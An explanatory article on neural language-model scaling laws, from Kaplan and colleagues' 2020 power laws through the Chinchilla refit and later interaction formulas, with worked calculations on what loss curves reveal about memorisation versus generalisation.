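# Scaling laws for neural language models, and what they imply about memorising and generalising

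## Models, loss and power laws: the background

Neural scaling laws are measured relationships between a language model's prediction error and the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, the amount of text it is trained on, and the amount of computation used to train it. Over wide ranges, the error falls along a smooth, simple curve as any one of these grows, as long as the other two don't limit it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the best-known early curves, for transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models. Developers train small models, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate from it before committing a large budget.

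People also use the scaling laws as evidence about what happens inside a model, particularly whether a larger model predicts better because it has stored more of its training text or because it has learned more of the regularities of language. Interpreting the laws this way requires some background.

### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. In their data, a word took 1.4 tokens on average, and a token covered an average of 4.3 characters. To write text, a computer draws one token according to the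 model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and N is their number. Some of them are in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers differ on whether to count these. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the trends were cleaner without them, and by this count their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

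A training run begins with random parameters. The computer feeds the model a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once, which completes one step, and moves on to the next batch. The standard run in the 2020 experiments had 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion tokens. The dataset, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, held only 22.9 billion tokens, so the run went through it nearly six times. Dataset size, written D, here means the 22.9 billion tokens in the dataset, however many times they are repeated. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token processed.

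This procedure adjusts the model's parameters using only the error. It does not specify whether a parameter should store a fragment of a particular web page or part of a general rule.

### Cross-entropy loss

The error here is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all positions in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39 nats per token. With logarithms to base 2, the terms are 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is 2 bits per token. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

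A model that always faced four equally likely options would have a loss of 2 bits. A model that puts all its probability on the right token every time has a loss of zero, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. The loss penalises confident errors heavily. If the model gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand, that token adds 6.9 nats.

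Loss per token depends on token length, so comparisons between models with different vocabularies need a common unit, usually the character or the byte. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a language-model estimate of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token for English text. At three to four characters per token, this is about one bit per character. Claude Shannon reached a similar figure around 1950 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text.

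### Loss as the length of a code

Loss is also the number of bits that a text takes up after compression with the model's help. This meaning is important for questions about storage.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the four-letter string AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of that stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter multiplies the interval's width by that letter's probability, so the final width is the probability of the whole string. The coder then writes a binary number that identifies the final interval. A narrower interval takes more digits. The count is, give or take a digit or two, the negative base-2 logarithm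 of the width, which equals the sum of the per-token losses in bits. AIXI is encoded as 0101010, and anyone with the same model can retrace the steps to recover the letters exactly.

So lowering the loss is the same task as shortening the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file to 8.3% of their original size. The common compression program gzip reduced them to 32.3%.

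This comparison leaves out the size of the model, which the recipient needs as well as the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 times as much space as the text. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, which Delétang and colleagues trained on the first tenth of the same file, still beat gzip with its own size included, with a compression rate of 17.7%. Chinchilla's training data also contained Wikipedia, so some of the 8.3% may reflect skill at predicting encyclopedic prose and some may reflect recall of these articles. The compression rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

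### Irreducible loss

No model can predict the tosses of a fair coin with an average loss below one bit. A model that wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.8 will average 1.32 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the coin's randomness and 0.32 from the model's error. Text is also partly unpredictable, because a sentence can often continue in several ways. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text. The rest, called the reducible loss or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

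Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) applied this split to the scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* by fitting curves of the form "constant plus a falling term". They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data, assuming that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. They could estimate the constant well for small images but not for language, because the losses of the largest models then available showed no sign of levelling off.

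Better estimates of the floor now exist, but they are still loose. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured models on web pages collected in August 2026. The smallest public models tested, with 7 million parameters, had an average loss of 1.064 nats per byte, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334. The best-fitting value for the floor is 0.317, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of that range is DeepSeek's own loss, because the floor cannot be higher than a loss a model has already achieved. The best model's reducible loss on this text could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.074 nats per byte.

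The floor also depends on how much preceding text a model may use. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the loss per character on web text and Wikipedia was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, while on poetry it seemed to level out. The split between avoidable and unavoidable loss holds only for averages. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that we cannot tell how much of the loss on a single word was unavoidable, at least without asking people how they would have continued the sentence.

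### Training loss and test loss

Training loss is measured on the text a model learns from, and test loss on text kept out of training. A model that only memorised its training text would have a very low training loss but a high test loss, so the scaling laws concern test loss. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing.

When data are scarce, the training loss and test loss diverge. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters on samples of different sizes. On a small sample, the test loss at first followed that of a run with unrestricted data, then rose above it while the training loss kept falling. This is overfitting, in which the model fits the peculiarities of a limited sample and predicts new text less well as a result. Kaplan and colleagues used the usual remedy, which is to stop training once the test loss stops falling.

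Kaplan and colleagues found that the gap between a model's training loss and test loss considerably overstates overfitting. They instead measured overfitting by comparing the model's test loss with that of an equally large model that had ample data. The gap overstates overfitting because a model can lower its training loss by retaining details of the training text without doing any worse on new text.

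A low test loss does not rule out memorisation, because held-out text may have near-copies in the training data. Web pages quote one another and repeat the same licences, notices and famous passages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose recent pages to limit this overlap, but acknowledge that old quotations and boilerplate may remain.

### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. For models with enough data and training, Kaplan and colleagues fitted test loss to parameter count (without embeddings) as

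L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, that depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, or about 0.95. The formula gives 2.64 nats per token for a model of 250 million parameters, 2.50 for 500 million and 2.38 for a billion. Each doubling takes off the same 5%, which is a slightly smaller amount each time. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the relation is a straight line, and the exponent is its downward slope.

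This formula has no floor, so the loss would approach zero as N grew without limit. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to level off eventually, because the entropy of language is not zero, but their data showed no sign of flattening. Adding a floor changes the exponent. If 1.2 nats of the losses above were irreducible, the reducible part would fall from 1.44 to 1.30 to 1.18, or about 10% per doubling, which corresponds to an exponent near 0.15. Both formulas fit the three measurements tolerably well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who subtract a floor and count all parameters, report exponents of 0.19 to 0.31 for the public model families they fitted. An exponent means little without its formula, so these figures are not directly comparable with 0.076.

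Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) describes them as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, which hold while the architecture, data mixture, training method and tokens stay comparable.

### The interpretation to be tested

A common interpretation of the scaling laws is that a model's size determines how much it can store, and the distribution of its training data, meaning the relative frequency of different kinds of text, facts and tasks, determines what it produces.

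Scaling laws describe average loss, which does not show whether a larger model improved by memorising more of its training data or by predicting text better in general. Loss can be read as a code length, in bits per token. Suppose that a small model has a loss of 3 bits on every token of a 1,000-token test text, and that 100 of those tokens belong to a software licence that also appears in the training data. One larger model has memorised the licence, so its loss is zero on those 100 tokens and still 3 bits on each of the others. Another has not memorised the licence but has a loss of 2.7 bits on every token. Both average 2.7 bits per token. A power law fitted to such averages would be the same in either case, so, in Zhao's words, it "does not identify the mechanism by itself".

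Real averages do hide such mixtures. Scheibner and colleagues studied how a model's average uncertainty falls slowly as it reads further into a text. About half of the fall came from a growing group of tokens that the model could predict with near certainty, and half from a modest improvement across the others. They varied the length of the context, not the size of the model, so their result does not settle the question about size, but it shows that one smooth curve can combine very different changes.

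The second half of the interpretation has even less direct support in the laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on one collection of web pages, so their curves cannot show what a different mixture of text would have done. Loss also scores the probabilities a model gives to text people have already written, not "what it produces" when it generates text. Lower loss usually comes with better generated text, but Delétang and colleagues note that theory does not strongly guarantee this, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next and small errors can accumulate.

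## What Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020

Researchers had reported power laws in machine learning long before 2020. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, cites one from as early as 2001, which Banko and Brill found between the amount of training text and the error on a task of choosing between easily confused words. Kaplan and colleagues, mainly at OpenAI, covered a much wider range of scales. They also varied model size, dataset size and training time in combination, which let them fit formulas for how these quantities interact.

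### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on WebText2, their collection of web pages. They varied the amount of data by training on subsets of its 23 billion tokens, the smallest containing about 22 million.

A transformer is a stack of layers that represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Excluding embeddings, the model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has 1.47 billion parameters. One with 2 layers and a width of 128 has only 393,000, and its embedding table would add 6.4 million. For small models, a count that includes embeddings mostly reflects the size of the vocabulary. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against parameter count, models of different depths fell on different curves if embeddings were included, but nearly all fell on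 a single curve if they were excluded.

To isolate the effect of model size, the researchers trained each model on the full dataset until its loss had almost stopped falling. To isolate the effect of dataset size, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the test loss stopped improving. To study the two together, they varied both, used the same stopping rule, and added 10% dropout. Dropout at this rate randomly switches off a tenth of a model's internal signals at each training step so that its predictions don't depend too heavily on any of them.

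Early stopping and dropout both limit how closely a model fits the details of its training text. They make sense when the aim is the lowest test loss, but they make these runs a poor guide to how much a model could memorise without them.

### The laws for size, data and compute

The law for model size has an exponent of 0.076. The law for data has the same form:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

Here D_c is a constant of about 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens. For compute, written C, the law is

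L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

where C_c is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

| What doubles | Exponent | Change in loss | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | Ample data, training almost to convergence |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% lower | Large model, early stopping |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% lower | Best model size for the budget, ample data, small batches |

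The compute figure includes a correction for batch size. Larger batches reduce the number of steps a model needs, but beyond a critical batch size they mostly waste computation. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed with batches far below that size. Without this correction, the exponent is 0.057. The critical batch size roughly doubles for every 13% fall in the loss and does not depend directly on model size.

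The trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data. The law for data was therefore tested over the narrowest range, although it matters most for understanding what a model learns from its training text.

### The joint formula

Each of these laws applies only when nothing else limits the model. For cases in which size and data both matter, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a single formula:

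L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

They fitted it to all the runs together and got α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. These values differ a little from those of the separate laws.

The bracket contains a model term, which shrinks as the parameter count grows, and a data term, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Raising their sum to the outer exponent gives the loss. With unlimited data, the data term disappears and the inner and outer exponents multiply to give α_N, leaving the law for model size. With an infinitely large model, the model term disappears, leaving the law for dataset size.

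This behaviour at the extremes was one of three principles behind the formula. The second was that changing the vocabulary should only multiply the loss by a constant, which new values of N_c and D_c can absorb. The third was that, for large datasets, the loss caused by limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D, because the random peculiarities of a sample, measured by its variance, shrink at that rate. The data term is therefore a plain D_c / D, while the model term has its own exponent. Kaplan and colleagues were less confident in this third principle than in the other two, and considered the formula's fit to the data its main justification. The fit was excellent except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 steps.

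Take a model of 100 million parameters and a dataset of a billion tokens. N_c / N is 640,000, and raising it to the power 0.738 (0.076 divided by 0.103) gives a model term of about 19,200. The data term is 18,000. Their sum, 37,200, raised to the power 0.103, gives a loss of 2.96 nats per token. The same calculation for larger models and datasets gives these results:

| Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Loss (nats per token) |
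|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 billion | 19,200 | 18,000 | 2.96 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 3,500 | 18,000 | 2.79 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 19,200 | 1,800 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 3,500 | 1,800 | 2.42 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 0.16, and increasing the data tenfold lowers it by 0.17. Doing both lowers it by 0.54, well over the 0.33 sum of the separate gains, because the bracket stays large if either of its terms does.

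Newer experiments support this interaction. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) analysed a published set of 404 training runs and 134 of their own, with most models between 100 million and 6 billion parameters. They estimated how the benefit of a larger model changes as the dataset grows. It changed across the whole range, mostly in the direction of the worked example, whereas the additive formula that later became standard implies no change. Their formula keeps an outer exponent like Kaplan's but lets the model and data terms shrink at independent rates, which Kaplan's formula ties together.

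Other parts of the 2020 formula have held up less well. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that it has no upper limit, so the predicted loss goes to infinity as the data run out, far above the 10.8 nats a model would score by giving every token equal probability. Like the law for model size, it has no lower limit either. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), researchers fitted the formula to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used it to predict the loss of runs with other ratios. It accounted for about half of the variation in loss, against 78% for the additive formula. Part of the gap came from fits in which two of the constants never moved from their starting values.

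Even if model size governs storage and data govern output, the interaction between them makes it risky to assign part of the loss to each. Of the 0.54-nat improvement in the last row of the table, 0.21 nats appear only when the model and the dataset grow together, and the formula provides no way to attribute that part to either one.

### Overfitting as lost test performance

Kaplan and colleagues expressed their measure of overfitting, the comparison with an equally large model that has ample data, as a proportion:

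δL = L(N, D) / L(N, ∞) − 1

Kaplan and colleagues could not train on unlimited data, so they used the full WebText2 dataset as an approximation. All but their largest models showed no sign of overfitting on it.

In the worked example, the model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.96 when trained on a billion tokens. With unlimited data its loss would be 2.76, so δL is about 7%. With 10 billion tokens, δL falls to just under 1%.

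According to the joint formula, the penalty δL depends only on the data term divided by the model term, which is proportional to N^0.74 / D. The measured values followed this ratio closely. To keep δL the same in a model with 8 times the parameters, the dataset must grow by a factor of 8^0.74, or about 4.7, which the paper rounds to 5. Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that a model needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to reduce the penalty to 0.02, roughly the difference in loss between runs with different random starting points. A model with 100 million parameters therefore needs 4.2 billion tokens, or 42 per parameter. A model with a billion parameters needs 23 billion tokens, or 23 per parameter, which is practically the whole of WebText2. These numbers depend on the training method, since the researchers did not adjust dropout as they changed the size of the model and dataset.

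A larger model can have a higher δL and still have a lower test loss. With the dataset fixed at a billion tokens, going from 100 million to a billion parameters raises δL from 7% to about 20% but lowers the test loss from 2.96 to 2.79. δL rises because extra data would reduce the larger model's loss more.

δL compares two test losses, so it doesn't measure how much text a model has memorised. Memorised passages that don't worsen the model's predictions on new text leave δL unchanged. A model could also have a high δL without memorising any passages, because a small dataset contains too few examples of rare words and constructions to learn from. Developers can use the 8-to-5 rule to work out how much text to collect to avoid losing test performance, but not how much text a model has memorised.

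Kaplan and colleagues, who stopped training early, did not see the sharp transition that other researchers had found in networks as large as their datasets.

### Model shape

Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

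This result fits the idea of parameters as storage space, where the total matters more than the layout. But comparisons between designs with the same number of parameters show that what a network computes with them also affects the loss. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers of equal size on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones. Recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters several times over, did slightly better than ordinary transformers of equal size but used more computation.

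### Sample efficiency

Larger models reached the same test loss after fewer steps and fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues described this with a formula for training on ample data:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would eventually reach, and the second is how much further training would still reduce the loss. S is the smallest number of training steps that could produce the result, which requires very large batches. N_c is 6.5 × 10¹³ and S_c is about 2,100.

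Suppose the target is a loss of 3.0 nats. A model with 100 million parameters would eventually reach 2.80, so the second part of the loss, which shrinks with training, has to fall to 0.20. That takes about 18,000 steps. A model with a billion parameters would eventually reach 2.35, so it meets the target when the second part is still 0.65, after about 3,700 steps. The larger model also needs only about a fifth as many tokens, because the critical batch size depends on the loss and not on the size of the model. But it uses ten times as much computation per token, so it needs about twice as much computation in total. The largest model in the experiments needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest to reach the same loss.

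Large models learn faster in the sense that each batch improves their predictions on other text by more than it improves a small model's. The measurement does not cover how much of the batch itself either model retains, so it does not show whether large models memorise more readily.

### Performance on other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models, which had trained only on WebText2, on English Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a broad crawl of the web) and two collections of books. On each of these datasets, the loss fell with model size at almost the same rate as on WebText2, and the gap from the WebText2 loss grew only very slowly.

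A model's loss on WebText2 almost completely determined its loss on other text collections. A large model partway through training did as well on those collections as a smaller model that had finished training with the same WebText2 loss. The number of layers did not affect this relationship either. Henighan and colleagues later found a similar pattern with generated mathematics problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss performed about equally on problems harder than any in the training data.

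Predictions improved on kinds of text that were absent from the training set, which is evidence of generalisation. That evidence is limited to books, encyclopedia articles and web pages, which have much of their language in common. The gap reflects the choice of training text, and a larger model did not close it.

### Dividing a compute budget

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues used the formula for L(N, S) to find the balance that gives the lowest loss. At that point, shifting a little compute between model size and training steps leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when the second term of the formula is about a tenth of the first (0.077 divided by 0.76), so it is best to stop training when the loss is about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

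Researchers at the time usually trained for much longer. The efficient method uses 65% less compute than training a smaller model until it is 2% above its eventual loss, and it reaches the same loss. It does this with 2.7 times as many parameters and about an eighth as many steps.

As the amount of compute, C, grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 5.4 times as large and be trained on about 1.9 times as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens go into larger batches, because the best number of training steps grows only as C^0.03. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

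The paper concludes that "Big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The GPT-3 paper, as quoted in the blog post *the scaling inconsistency*, cites the 2020 analysis for the choice to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Later work gave data a much larger share of any added compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference to the 2020 experiments using small models and leaving embedding parameters out of the count of model size.

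### The contradiction near a trillion parameters

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all remain true as compute grew. To keep overfitting under control, data must grow as N^0.74, where N is model size. If model size grows with compute C at the compute-efficient rate, data must grow as C^0.54. But compute-efficient training uses data that grow only as C^0.27. The laws therefore imply that, with enough compute, a model would overfit even though it sees each token only once.

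The laws for compute and data also conflict at large budgets. With efficient training, the loss falls as C^−0.050, but the data law implies that the lowest loss achievable with the available text falls only as about C^−0.03. Beyond some budget, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than any model could achieve with that much text. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Because the two exponents are so close, doubling the number of tokens assumed for each budget raises the compute at the crossing more than tenfold.

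Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the laws must fail at or before this crossing. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing has extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy of text.

At 4.3 characters per token, 1.7 nats per token is about 0.40 nats per character. The best model Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested in 2026 had a loss of 0.334 nats per byte, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. The comparison is rough because they used different web pages, but it suggests that the floor is below the conjectured value.

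Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of small images and suggested an explanation that does not involve entropy, which they presented as plausible but did not test. In their hypothesis, a small model learns only part of what it could from a passage on the first pass. As models grow, they come closer to learning everything they can from the dataset in a single pass. The gains from faster learning then run out, the compute curve bends to follow the law for data, and further progress requires more text.

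### Later readings of the paper

Kaplan and colleagues use the word "capacity" informally, although it can suggest storage. They describe a model of fixed size as "capacity-limited" when explaining why extra data eventually stop helping. They also suggest that models trained on passages of only 8 tokens predict early tokens well because all their capacity is available for that task. They do not measure capacity in bits or give evidence about what fills it.

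Later writers have made the image more concrete. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model to a telescope, with capacity as the width of the aperture and the amount of training or data as the exposure time. In *the scaling inconsistency*, data are a quarry, a larger model is a more efficient extractor, and the law for data gives the total information available to extract. Both images help explain why size and data can partly substitute for each other, but neither distinguishes memorised sentences from learned rules. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) describes the laws as a guide to dividing compute between model size and data, which is closer to what the experiments measured.

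Kaplan and colleagues did not measure memorisation in their 2020 paper. They did not test whether their models, given the opening of a training passage, would continue it word for word, or estimate how much information about particular documents the parameters held. Their closest observation concerned the gap between training and test loss, and they did not investigate its cause.

Kaplan and colleagues also had no theory to explain the laws. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and hoped that someone would find the equivalent of the molecular theory. They called some of the relations "especially mysterious", including the dependence on model size, which the storage interpretation is meant to explain. They wrote that without a theory, it was hard to know when to trust the laws.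 Researchers have since proposed several theories, including one in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022).

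## How later work changed the balance between parameters and data

Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most additional compute on larger models lasted about two years. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should increase both about 3.2 times, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. The result became known as the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it.

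### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their parameter counts include embeddings. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, making them much larger than most of Kaplan's. Each run made less than one full pass through the data, so D here counts tokens the model saw only once.

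They estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. They trained each size of model for four different durations and picked out, for every amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small for its budget reaches its limits, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the loss traces a valley with the best size at the bottom. By these two methods, the best size grows as C^0.50 and C^0.49, where C is compute. Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

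L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the best model size grow as C^0.46, where C is training compute. By the paper's first method, a model with a billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens and one with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion, which is the origin of the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

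DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. According to the new estimates, the best model for the same compute would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a varied collection of texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

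Chinchilla also recalled more facts than Gopher. In a closed-book test, a model has no documents to consult, so its answers have to come from its parameters. On Natural Questions, with 64 worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla answered 35.5% correctly and Gopher 28.2%. Parameter count may limit how much a model can hold, but Gopher held fewer of these facts with four times the parameters, so it must have been well short of any such limit. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differed in optimiser, tokenisation and the proportions of their data sources, and because Chinchilla's training text, which was four times as large, was more likely to contain the test questions.

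### The additive formula and its refit

The formula comes from comparing three predictors. An ideal predictor, which uses the true probabilities, has a loss of E. The best possible transformer with N parameters has a loss higher by A / N^α. The transformer that training produces has a loss higher still, by B / D^β, because it was trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. People usually call these three terms the irreducible loss, the error from limited size and the error from limited data.

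Each term covers more than its label suggests. The size term includes every shortcoming of the best N-parameter transformer, whether it lacks room for facts or can't carry out a computation that the text requires. The data term combines the effects of too little text and too little training, because in a single pass every additional token is also additional training.

The published constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph. The original fit matched them badly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected formula is

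L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts the other two methods. The corrected constants imply about 20, and they make the best model size grow as C^0.51, where C is training compute. The two fitted exponents have standard errors of 0.02, but B is much less certain, with a standard error of 1,293.

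The corrected formula shows where Gopher's budget went wrong:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

A budget is well divided between parameters and tokens when 1% more of either would lower the loss by the same amount. This happens when the size term times α equals the data term times β. For Chinchilla, both products are about 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters.

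### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, regardless of how long each run was. Later experiments found other causes.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of non-embedding parameters. The embedding table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with around 10 million non-embedding parameters. They used the rewritten law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models spanning Kaplan's range of sizes. When they fitted a power law to these curves, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though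 the underlying law had an exponent near 0.5. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started from a close imitation of Kaplan's training method and changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 runs. Their starting point corresponds to Kaplan's exponent before the correction for batch size, which was 0.88. These are their results on one collection of web text:

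| Cumulative change to the method | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out along with the embeddings, so this correction overlaps with Pearce and Song's. Their warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than some small models should have trained in total. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get through it, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. Hoffmann's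 own explanation was that the learning rate's decay did not match the length of training, but correcting this made little difference.

Because all these causes concern accounting and tuning, the 2020 conclusion that model size mattered more than data was not evidence about how language models use their parameters.

### Interaction between size and data

The Chinchilla formula adds a size term to a data term, so going from one to ten billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model sees a billion tokens or a trillion. In the 404 published runs, Videau and colleagues found that extra parameters lower the loss more when the model sees more data, as in Kaplan's formula. The mixed derivative of the loss with respect to parameters (N) and data (D) is mostly negative in those runs, whereas an additive formula makes it zero.

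Their formula, the Skaling law, adds one exponent to Chinchilla's:

L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the additive formula. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the 404 runs and on their own 134 runs. At k = 0.41, when the sum in the bracket is half as large, a given reduction in the size term lowers the predicted loss by about 1.5 times as much.

Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to part of each set and predicted the rest. The table gives the average percentage error in the predicted loss:

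| Runs to predict | 404-run set: additive | 404-run set: Skaling | 134-run set: additive | 134-run set: Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more tokens | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The bottom row is based on only seven runs in one set and three in the other, and the improvement in the larger set is within the noise. The strength of the interaction also varies. k is 0.77 on Hoffmann's original measurements, where the two formulas predict about equally well, and between 0.77 and 0.90 on computer code. Videau and colleagues think differences in tuning may explain part of this variation.

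Because of this interaction, the size term does not measure a lack of storage alone. The fitted floor, E, is also uncertain, since allowing k to vary lowers it from 0.45 to 0.03 on the 404 runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on the others. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the near-zero value doesn't mean that text is almost fully predictable.

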